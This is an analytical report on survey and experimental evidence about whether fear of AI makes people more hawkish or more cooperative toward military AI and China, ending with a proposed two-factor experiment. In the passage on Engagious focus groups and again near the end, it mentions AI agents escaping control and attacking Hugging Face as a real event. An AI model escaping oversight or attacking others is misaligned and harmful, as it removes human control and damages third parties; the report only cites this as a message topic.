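Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how risky they think AI is, when they think military force is justified, and which military uses of AI they find appropriate. In their regression, people who saw AI as risky supported its military use slightly more than others who saw the same benefits in AI and were equally hawkish. The researchers had predicted that people who see AI as risky would support its military use less.

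This is stronger evidence than any pair of overall poll results, because the same people answered all the questions. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic worry, which only one of the four risk questions clearly measured, and even weaker about China, which hardly came up.

### What people rated

The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Jungherr and colleagues preregistered the study's predictions and main analysis before collecting any data.

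Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much the AI decided without a human.

| Use of AI | Lethal? | Average, United States | Average, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | No | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | 5.15 | 5.47 |
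| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Yes | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.31 | 4.98 |

Support was lower for the lethal uses in every country, and lowest for the fully autonomous system. That system's average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only among British respondents (3.89). The question called it a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues think people would have objected more to one built for attack. The main analysis used the average of each person's six ratings.

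Jungherr and colleagues measured perceived risk by asking people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment, that we risk losing control over our lives as AI makes more decisions, that AI will help political parties manipulate voters, and that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. Only the last is about extinction, although the one about losing control is fairly close to a worry about catastrophe. Someone who strongly agrees with the first three and is neutral about extinction averages 6.25, while someone who strongly agrees about extinction and is neutral about the rest averages 4.75 and so counts as much less worried. They report no separate result for the extinction statement, so their finding is about AI-risk worry in general.

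The hawkishness scale also has four statements. People said whether they agreed that war is sometimes necessary to protect their country's interests, that their country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics, and that it should do everything in its power, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. The fourth, that military force is never justified, is scored in reverse.

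Four more scales measured the perceived benefits of AI, opposition in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions, confidence in the international order, and trust in China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly.

### A small difference in the unexpected direction

Jungherr and colleagues then fitted a multilevel regression that controls for age, gender and education. It gives each country its own baseline level of support and estimates one coefficient per scale across all nine countries. Each coefficient in the table is the difference in support, on the scale from 1 to 7, associated with one extra point on the scale named in that row.

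| Scale | Predicted sign | All six uses | 95% interval | Fully autonomous system only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | + | +0.45 | 0.43 to 0.47 | +0.53 |
| Hawkishness | + | +0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 | +0.09 |
| Risks of AI | − | +0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | +0.15 |
| Confidence in international order | − | +0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | +0.04 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | − | −0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 | −0.13 |
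| Trust in major powers | − | −0.02 | −0.04 to 0.00 | +0.07 |

The model predicts that an American woman who averages 6 on the risk statements will be 0.3 points more supportive of military AI than one who averages 3, if they are the same age, have the same education, see the same benefits in AI, are equally hawkish and match on the other scales. If they differed by three points only on benefits, the predicted gap in support would be 1.35 points. If they differed by three points only on hawkishness, it would be about half a point.

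Three points is also a big difference in perceived risk, more than twice the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) in the American sample. So perceived risk is only weakly related to support for military AI when the other attitudes are held fixed. But with 9,000 respondents, the interval is narrow and well above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interval also rules out the negative coefficient that the researchers expected.

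The result holds up in two checks. The researchers had to estimate ratings for 1,097 people who rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess", from their other answers. Leaving these people out gives the same coefficient of 0.10. When the researchers let the coefficients differ between countries, the coefficient for risk averaged 0.11 and varied fairly little.

The result for the fully autonomous system is stranger. Jungherr and colleagues also calculated coefficients for a difference of one standard deviation in each attitude, which makes the scales easier to compare. Support for this system was 0.19 points higher among people one standard deviation higher on perceived risk, and 0.17 points lower among people one standard deviation higher on principled opposition. For hawkishness the figure was only +0.13. People who fear losing control of their lives to AI were thus,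 other things equal, more willing to let it kill without human control, and their fear predicted this better than hawkishness did. (The link with risk is not really tighter here than for the six uses together, where the figure is 0.13. Opinions on the autonomous system are more spread out, which makes most differences larger.)

### Worried people as a whole

The coefficient on perceived risk compares people who see the same benefits in AI, so it doesn't show whether worried people as a group are more supportive. Many people who see more risk in AI probably also see less benefit, and perceived benefit matters more than four times as much for support. If perceived benefit falls by 0.22 points for each extra point of perceived risk, the two cancel out, because 0.22 × 0.45 is about 0.10. If it falls by more than that, worried people will be less supportive than everyone else.

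The simple correlation between risk and support would settle this, but Jungherr and colleagues don't report it, even in their appendix. They report variance inflation factors, which show how well the other measures together predict each one. The factor for perceived risk is 1.18, so the other measures explain about 15% of its variation (1 − 1/1.18). Its correlation with any one of them is therefore at most about 0.39 (the square root of 0.15) in either direction.

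This gives a rough range for the missing figure. If we ignore everything except benefits, the difference in support that goes with one standard deviation of perceived risk is

0.13 + 0.63 × r

where r is the correlation between perceived risks and benefits, and 0.63 is the coefficient for one standard deviation of benefits. The result is zero when r is −0.21. As r goes from −0.39 to 0.39, the result goes from −0.12 to +0.38. So worried people as a whole could be a little less supportive of military AI than others, or clearly more supportive.

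An American poll from the same spring suggests that people who see AI as risky are less supportive of military AI. In March 2026 Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon because it wanted to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. YouGov (2026) is a rare poll that breaks down views on military use of AI by the effects people expect AI to have. Among people who expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, 52% thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, and 18% thought the military should be able to use them however it wants. Among people who expected positive effects, 40% thought companies should be able to restrict military use, and 45% thought the military should be able to use the tools however it wants.

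The 27-point gap between the hopeful and the worried in support for giving the military a free hand is too large to be chance, since The Economist/YouGov interviewed 1,563 adult citizens, about 250 of whom expected positive effects. Party explains some of the gap, because Republicans favoured a free hand by 47% to 24%, while only 10% of Democrats did. But party alone could explain all of it only if the Republican share were about 73 percentage points higher among the hopeful than among the worried (27 ÷ 37), which is hard to believe.

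This table and the nine-country regression are compatible. YouGov put good and bad effects on a single scale, so its worried respondents expect harm and not much benefit. In Jungherr and colleagues' model, someone two points higher on risk and two points lower on benefits would be 0.7 points less supportive of military AI (0.20 − 0.90). People who expect AI to do more harm than good seem warier of its military use, but mainly because they expect little benefit from AI. YouGov's question also asked who should set the limits, and some respondents may have been taking Anthropic's side against the Trump administration.

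### Why perceived risk might go with support

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people support military AI because they expect rivals to build it anyway. On this account, people worry about AI because they think it is powerful, and a country that refuses it while others develop it looks defenceless. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. The same reasoning underlies the expectation that fear of AI makes people hawkish. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, notes that Americans' support for autonomous weapons rises when they hear that other countries are developing them.

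The survey's other results give little support to the idea that fear of rivals explains the coefficient. Trust in China did not predict support for military AI in any of the nine countries. If fear of rivals were the explanation, people who distrust China should be more supportive, especially in Taiwan and the United States. The coefficient was −0.02 per point of trust in Taiwan and practically zero in the United States, and both intervals included zero. Distrust of Russia did go with more support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, by 0.04 to 0.05 per point, so a threatening neighbour can matter. Confidence in the international order also predicted more support, with the same 0.10 coefficient as perceived risk. This is a further problem for the explanation, because the researchers expected people who think international rules work to see less need for AI weapons.

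None of this refutes the account, because the trust question was about behaving responsibly in the world, and someone can think China fairly responsible and still expect it to build AI weapons. Jungherr and colleagues don't report whether the risk coefficient is larger among people who distrust China, which would help test the account.

The researchers also suggest that the risk statements partly measure how important people think AI is. AI can't put millions out of work, sway elections or threaten humanity unless it works very well, so a respondent who thinks it is mostly hype will disagree with all four statements and may also see no point in letting it choose targets. Fear of rivals does not explain why worries about jobs and voters would go with support for battlefield AI, but this does. The researchers add that people who know more about AI may see both more benefit and more risk. But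 the regression already controls for perceived benefits, and a belief that AI is powerful should show up in those answers too. They may not capture all of it, since the benefit statements are about economic growth, government planning, political parties and existential threats, not how capable AI is. The study did not measure that belief or people's attention to AI.

The coefficient may also come from respondents' habit of picking high numbers, since all the risk statements point in the same direction, as do the six ratings of military uses. The same habit could explain why confidence in the international order, also measured with statements that all point in the same direction, had the same unexpected coefficient.

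A habit of agreeing could also have affected the coefficient for principled opposition, even though it was about zero. People answered that question by agreeing or disagreeing too, and those who object to autonomous weapons should support military AI less, so a real negative link could have cancelled out a positive one created by habit. For the three non-lethal uses alone, the coefficient was slightly positive (+0.03). That could be habit, or it could be that people who object to autonomous weapons like to see AI put to milder uses.

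The averages in the appendix suggest that many respondents agreed with statements that contradict each other. Taiwanese respondents' average agreement was 5.31 with doing everything possible, including using military force, to prevent attacks, and 5.48 with the statement that military force is never justified. A consistent person's two answers should add up to about 8, because agreeing with one statement means disagreeing with the other. The averages add up to 10.8 in Taiwan, 9.8 in China and 8.7 in the United States. Some people probably meant that aggression is never justified but defence is. It is harder to explain why Taiwanese respondents averaged 5.71 on the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, but also 5.06 on support for a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

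Ipsos removed the most careless respondents, excluding 1,388 for rushing or giving the same answer all the way down a list and another 241 for failing attention checks. Holding perceived benefits fixed also removes part of the effect of any habit of agreeing with statements, since people with that habit will score high on benefits too. But the remaining association is only a tenth of a point, and a mild habit could produce that.

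The importance people attach to AI and their answering habits together seem to explain the pattern better than fear of rivals, which doesn't fit the results for trust in China or confidence in the international order. An analyst with the data could test for answering habits by adding up each person's answers to the two contradictory statements about force and controlling for that total. If the coefficient for risk then fell to zero, answering habits would account for the whole link between seeing AI as risky and supporting military AI.

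### Why this is not a measure of views on China

None of the six uses specified an enemy. A Finn who rated them probably had Russia in mind, and a respondent in Beijing certainly didn't have an attack by China in mind. One of the uses was finding safe evacuation routes, which few doves would oppose. Someone can accept AI that reads satellite images and still want a treaty. In a November 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 59% of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% did not, according to *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), a report on Chinese students' views of AI.

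The hawkishness scale doesn't mention China either, and it measures only willingness to use force.

The same data could show whether people who see more risk in AI are more hawkish or trust China less, which is much closer to this report's question. Jungherr and colleagues used all of these attitudes to predict support for military AI but did not publish how they relate to each other. The limit of 0.39 also applies here, so across the nine countries perceived risk cannot be very strongly linked to hawkishness in either direction. That limit is loose, but it does concern both attitudes in the same people.

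### Americans on AI and national security

In Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years, including 43% who thought it very likely (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). People were divided on whether AI would make risks to national security better (37%) or worse (41%).

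They also leaned against developing autonomous weapons, with 48% opposed and 39% in favour. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The headline mentions China, but the poll question was about other countries in general. Some respondents will have thought of China and others of Russia or Iran.

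These figures limit how far fear of foreign AI can explain support for AI weapons, because many people who expect foreign AI attacks still oppose the weapons. If 87% expected attacks and 48% opposed the weapons, at least 35% of adults (87 + 48 − 100) did both, or nearly three quarters of the opponents. Even when other countries build the weapons first, at least 19% of adults expect attacks and still oppose American AI weapons, which is well over half of the remaining opponents.

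Gallup's article doesn't break down results by worry about AI. Its closest comparison is by AI use, and non-users were more likely than users to expect AI to make security risks worse. Women, Democrats and adults under 40 were also more pessimistic. Axios reports that 42% of men and 32% of women expected AI to be good for national security, as did 44% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats. Men, Republicans and older people were more likely to support AI weapons. So the groups that are more pessimistic about AI's effect on national security are also more dovish, as in YouGov's poll, but this may not hold for individuals within those groups.

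The word "develop" may also have affected Gallup's result. In February 2026, Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults and gave them the option of supporting research on AI-controlled weapons without deployment. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49% chose this option and only 21% favoured deployment. Someone who fears both AI and a rival's AI might well choose research without deployment, since it keeps the country from falling behind without putting the weapons into use. Gallup didn't offer that option, so some of the 53% may want the US to have AI weapons but never use them.

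### Views in China

Chinese respondents in the nine-country survey saw the least risk in AI (4.56, compared with 5.30 in the United States) and the most benefit. They were also the most hawkish (5.27, compared with 4.89 in the United States) and the most supportive of military AI.

In the regression, which compares people within the same country who see the same benefits, perceived risk is positively linked to support for military AI. The national averages show the opposite pattern, with a correlation of about −0.5 across the nine countries, but this is mostly due to China. Without China, the correlation is about −0.1. Jungherr and colleagues warn that the averages are only roughly comparable, because people in different countries may use the same scale differently. The four answers on hawkishness were also less consistent with each other in China and Taiwan than in the other countries.

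Rivalry with the United States doesn't seem to explain Chinese support for military AI. Chinese respondents rated their trust in the United States at 3.22 out of 7, slightly higher than the 2.90 that Americans gave China. Chinese respondents who trusted the United States less were no more supportive of military AI than the rest.

Corvino and Li's survey is older and narrower, but it covered both catastrophe and cooperation. In April 2024 they surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in China. Only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Four fifths thought AI would do more good than harm. Still, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing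 large AI systems, while 43% opposed one.

The question on the United States asked students whether they agreed that AI will be developed safely "without cooperation between China and the United States". Some 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. A tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain this majority, because these students disagreed with the statement. But a student could believe that safety requires cooperation and still think that the United States will never cooperate, or that China should get ahead in the meantime.

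Corvino and Li add that the students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and that support for cooperation matches the Chinese government's position, so some may have given the safe answer. Students at two elite Beijing universities also don't represent the whole country. In the 2026 survey, Chinese internet users rated the statement that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats 4.89 out of 7 on average, which is hard to reconcile with the students' near-dismissal of the idea. The word "unchecked" makes that statement easier to agree with, and two years of news about AI may have changed some minds.

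Corvino and Li don't break down the answers on cooperation by worry about extinction, but the totals show that most students who thought cooperation necessary had some other reason. Even if all of the worried 17% were among the 61%, at least 43% of the students thought AI would not be safe without cooperation and did not agree that AI could threaten the human race. They may have been thinking of military accidents, or of surveillance, which the students ranked as the most concerning risk of AI.

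## Experiments that raise fear of AI or fear of China

In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, other things equal. This correlation doesn't show whether fear of AI increased their support. Some may have wanted a strong military first and come to fear AI by reading about enemy drones. Others may hold both views because of something the researchers didn't measure.

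In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive different information. With several hundred people in each group, the groups will be nearly alike in party, age, general fearfulness and tendency to agree with survey statements, and in traits nobody measured. If the people who read a warning about AI are then less supportive of an arms race, either the warning caused the difference or it arose by chance, and the margin of error shows how large a chance difference could be. People read the warning before they gave their views on an arms race, so those views can't have caused them to read it.

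An experiment measures only how reading a paragraph of text affects people minutes later, which may be quite different from the effect of worrying about AI for years.

### Three messages about an arms race

The best starting point is still a 2018 survey reported by Zhang and Dafoe (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence*. YouGov interviewed 2,000 American adults from 6 to 14 June for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance. Every respondent read that analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group of 510 read nothing more, while the others each read one of three additions, which are printed in full in the questionnaire.

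The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted far more government spending to keep American AI ahead of China's. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The war-risk message warned that the two countries might race to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, which could cause catastrophic accidents involving cyber and nuclear weapons. It ended with a quote from Elon Musk calling competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".

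The common-humanity message repeated that warning word for word but ended by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization", but that researchers could create it for the good of the world if they managed it properly.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order, from strongly agree (2) to strongly disagree (−2). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research or common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of a race, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

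The table gives the share who agreed with each statement and the change in average score compared with the control group, leaving out people who answered "I don't know". The changes, calculated from the published answers, each have a margin of error of about 0.16, or slightly more after accounting for the survey's weights.

| Message | Agree: invest more | Change in score | Agree: cooperate | Change in score |
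|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – | 49% | – |
| Nationalist | 48% | −0.09 | 46% | −0.11 |
| War risk | 46% | −0.19 | 50% | +0.06 |
| Common humanity | 50% | −0.01 | 51% | +0.05 |

Only the war-risk message had an effect larger than its margin of error, and only on military investment. The share who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27% decrease in agreement, but that figure appears to be the fall in the average score as a share of the control group's average, which was only about 0.6. Zhang and Dafoe's summary, that the message "slightly decreases" support, describes the effect more accurately.

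Even the slight decrease may be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a change that large in about one in 60 tests, but the researchers ran six tests, one for each pairing of three messages with two statements. Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* explains that elsewhere in the survey they divided the threshold for significance by the number of tests. By that standard, chance would have to produce a change this large in fewer than one in 120 tests, so the decrease would not be significant.

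The common-humanity message is another reason for doubt, because it contained the same warning about uncontrollable military AI and had no visible effect. Across the two groups that read the warning, support for military investment fell by 0.10, with a margin of error of 0.13. Perhaps the other message had its effect because of Musk's talk of a world war, in which case people were reacting to fear of war between two states and not to fear of AI. Or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled the effect of the warning in the common-humanity message.

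The nationalist message about a secret Chinese Manhattan Project did not raise support for military AI, and if anything support fell. Support should have risen if fear of China makes people hawkish. However, the control group had also just read about an arms race with China, so people may have learned little from the extra message.

None of the three messages is a clean test of whether fear of AI makes people more or less hawkish. Both warnings described AI as dangerous because of the race, so they raised AI's dangers and the race together. The researchers also did not ask respondents how worried they were about AI after the message and before the two statements, so a message that has no effect may have failed to frighten anyone.

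The survey also asked respondents how they expected machines that outperform people at almost all economically relevant tasks to affect humanity, and 12%, or about 240 people, chose "extremely bad", with possible human extinction. This evidence has not been used, but anyone with the individual responses could check whether those people favored military investment or cooperation more than other respondents did. The margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points, and the responses date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

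### Arming and cooperating at once

Respondents did not treat the two policies as alternatives. About half agreed with each, and the correlation between the two ratings was −0.05, so knowing that someone wanted to cooperate with China told you almost nothing about whether they also wanted to out-invest it. (Zhang and Dafoe write that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured investment. That can't be squared with a correlation near zero, since nearly half of the whole sample favoured investment. The 29% is probably the share of respondents who agreed with both.)

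The correlation was −0.12 among people who read the war-risk message and −0.06 in the control group. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that the message made people more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive, but with about 430 people answering in each group, a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

They also conclude that anyone who wants to communicate the dangers of an arms race has to explain that American investment in military AI makes Chinese cooperation less likely, and they suggest trying opinion articles or videos. This is a sensible hypothesis, but they didn't test it, because none of their messages made that argument. Both statements already mentioned a downside, and people agreed anyway. Some may not have thought it through. Others may believe, as many people who have thought it through do, that a country negotiates better from strength, and they would think the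 explanation was wrong. People's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown could also have hidden some opposition between the policies.

The near-zero correlation is a reason not to compare worried and unworried people on a single scale from dove to hawk, because a message could make people want both more weapons and more talks.

### Asking the same people twice

Pollsters sometimes use a simpler method: they ask a question, bring up China, and ask the question again. America's New Majority Project did this in a 2024 poll on whether policy should limit rapid AI development in the United States or allow it. At first, 66% wanted limits and 19% wanted rapid development. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

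So at least 16% of voters, about a quarter of those who had wanted limits, stopped supporting them when reminded of China. This is one of the larger shifts in any poll on the subject, but the poll may overstate how much fear of China overrides caution, because nobody was asked the question a second time without hearing about China. Some people change their answer merely because being asked again suggests that their first one was unsatisfactory. Many can also guess which answer the new information is meant to encourage, and may give it. On the other hand, the poll could understate the effect, because people who like to seem consistent may stick to an answer they now doubt.

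The China material was also one-sided. Respondents were asked whether the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid development at home (43% agreed), and whether they trusted the party to keep an international agreement limiting AI (74% did not). Nobody seems to have given them the argument that an AI race is dangerous in itself.

With random assignment, the pollsters would have asked half the sample about China first and the other half about something neutral, then asked everyone the question about limits once. The difference between the two halves' answers would be the effect of thinking about China. Wording alone can change answers a lot. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was a centre with no AI rules and 38% when the alternative had guardrails. That gap could appear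 without anyone changing their opinion of data centres.

The project that sponsored the poll divides Americans into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority", and it advises readers that the Chinese threat can "soften support for restrictions" on AI. A group looking for the most effective message against regulation has good reason to make its prompt as strong as possible, so the 50% who still wanted limits after hearing it are stronger evidence of support for regulation. At least 10% of respondents thought Chinese leadership the greater danger and still did not choose rapid development. Swartz also reports majority support for stricter rules, even at the risk of ceding the lead.

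The same weakness affects before-and-after studies of fear of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, who rated the risk from AI and its priority before and after the discussion. People who attend a talk about extinction are not a typical audience, and without a comparison group, the change in their answers could have come from the arguments or from anything else about the event.

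### When a rival builds the weapons first

The oldest line of experiments is on autonomous weapons. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that most opposed these weapons, including most military personnel. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm that opposition was. Some respondents got a plain question about the weapons, while others were also told, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

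In *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected to drawing conclusions about public morality from framed questions. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he was measuring how much context changes opinion, and he is right that comparing framed and unframed questions is the way to do that. He also concedes that he included no version in which autonomous weapons were definitely worse than other weapons, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them to begin with. His experiment therefore shows that context can raise support for autonomous weapons, but not how easily fear of the technology would lower it.

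He used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, not a cross-section of the country. Random assignment still makes the comparison between his groups fair, but the effect might be larger or smaller in the general population.

The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports Horowitz as saying that moral qualms about autonomous weapons "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying them. Polls suggest that some of these qualms do. In a 2018 Brookings Institution survey cited by *Adopting AI* (2023), 30% of respondents supported developing AI for warfare, and 45% did if adversaries were developing similar weapons. Axios reported a similar rise, of 14 points, from Gallup's 2025 poll. The similarity is reassuring, but neither pollster split its sample at random.

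*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment with 2,500 American respondents. People became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals were already developing them, but also when they learned that allies were. The researchers attribute this to security concerns, which explain the first result better than the second, because an ally's weapons are no threat. News that anybody is building a weapon may make it seem normal or inevitable, and this could account for some of the effect attributed to fear of rivals. Isolating the effect of fear would require subtracting the effect of learning about allies' weapons from the effect of learning about rivals' weapons.

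Competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Here again, people became more supportive of arming but no less supportive of cooperation, which suggests that the two questions may draw on different attitudes. If a study had measured only support for the weapons, its results would have suggested that fear of a rival makes people more hawkish overall.

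### Newer experiments on danger and rivalry

Some recent experiments vary how dangerous the technology is. *Algorithmic Aversion?* examines three possible objections to autonomous weapons among 999 American citizens: that they are prone to accidents, that it is unclear who is responsible when they go wrong, and that death by machine is undignified. A preregistered experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China comes closest to varying both the danger and the enemy. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, they varied what they told respondents about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, but the identity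 of the enemy made no significant difference.

This is modest evidence against the idea that a dangerous technology becomes more attractive when the opponent is another country. It applies only loosely to AI catastrophe, because a weapon that hits the wrong building is a different danger from a system that escapes control. An unnamed aggressive state also may not bring China to mind, and the comparison was with terrorists, whom many people will be at least as willing to attack.

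*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Researchers showed people packages of AI rules whose features varied at random, and used their choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. People who saw AI as riskier gave more weight to safety over innovation. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international ones. The researchers randomized the rules people saw but not how risky they thought AI was, so the link between perceived risk and safety is a correlation. That link also concerns how strict the rules should be, not whether they should be international. On the latter question, the researchers compared people by their willingness to give up sovereignty to solve global problems, which is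 a view about cooperation rather than AI.

In *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* (2025), Betai and Chen registered a plan to give 3,500 to 4,000 people, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, one of six short lessons about AI or none. One lesson is about geopolitical competition, and the outcomes include support for global cooperation on AI, so the experiment could measure how learning about rivalry affects that support. It can't measure the effect of fear of losing control of AI, because none of the lessons covers that risk. The registration lists no results.

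Campaigners' tests are more topical and less rigorous. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. Engagious recommends starting with present harms such as lost jobs, then describing the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face, and only then raising catastrophe. Some conservative men worried that China would not be bound by any limits, yet most of them backed a binding international agreement. Focus groups are good at finding objections like this one, but they can't show how many people share them or whether the messages caused them.

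A small pilot reported in *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* suggests that a frightening story about conflict might make people expect more cooperation. After 42 people considered a scenario of national conflict driven by AI, their average estimate of the chance that the United States and China would agree to a robust pause rose from 13% to 19%. The sample is too small to do more than justify a proper study, and the estimates show how likely people thought a pause was, not whether they wanted one.

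### A test with two kinds of information

Researchers could test whether fear of AI leads to restraint, rivalry or neither by varying two things independently. A random half of the respondents would read about AI systems escaping human control, in a text that doesn't mention China or a race. In a separate random draw, half would read that Chinese developers are close behind American ones, and the other half would read that they are well behind. Both texts about China have to be true, which should be possible because there is evidence on each side. The two draws make four groups: danger and a close China, danger only, a close China only, and neither.

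Everyone would then answer the same questions about slowing American companies down, export controls, military AI and cooperation with China. The three expectations predict different effects of reading about loss of control:

| Outcome | If fear leads to restraint | If the two are unrelated | If fear leads to rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing American companies | More support | No change | Less support, mainly if China is close |
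| Export controls | More support or no change | No change | More support, mainly if China is close |
| Military AI | Less support | No change | More support, mainly if China is close |
| Cooperation with China | More support | No change | Less support |

People may support export controls for safety reasons, so that result has to be interpreted alongside the other answers. If someone who reads the warning becomes more supportive of both export controls and a slowdown at home, they are probably worried about the technology. If they instead become more supportive of export controls and military AI, they are thinking about China.

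The results for each outcome fit a simple equation:

support = a + b × danger + c × close China + d × danger × close China

Danger is 1 for people who read about loss of control and 0 for others. Close China is 1 for people who read that China is close and 0 for others. In an invented example, support for military AI is 40% among people who read neither text, 40% among those who read only about loss of control, 44% among those who read only that China is close, and 52% among those who read both. Then b is zero, c is 4 points and d is 8 points. In this example, fear of AI makes people more hawkish only when they think China is about to catch up. An experiment that varied danger alone, among people who thought China was far behind, would have found no effect.

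Opposite effects in the two parties could still cancel out, so researchers should record party before anyone reads anything, and compare the effects.

Researchers also need to check whether the warning made people more afraid of losing control of AI. The AI Policy Institute's statement about losing control would be a poor measure, because 84% already agreed with it in June. A better question would ask how likely people think such a loss of control is, from 0 to 100, which leaves room for answers to rise. Another group could read about progress in keeping AI under control, because lowering a fear can be as informative as raising it.

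If the warning makes an extra 10% of people worried and raises overall support for a slowdown by 3 points, then support rose by 30 points among the people it made worried (3 ÷ 0.10). This calculation assumes that the warning affects opinion only through worry. A story about OpenAI's agents might also make readers angry at the company, and some would support a slowdown for that reason.

The main obstacle is sample size. With 2,000 respondents, as many as Zhang and Dafoe had, the margin of error would be about 4 points for the average effect of each text but nearly 9 points for d, so the researchers could easily miss the 8-point effect in the example. They would need almost 10,000 respondents to reduce the margin for d to 4 points, and more if they weighted the responses.
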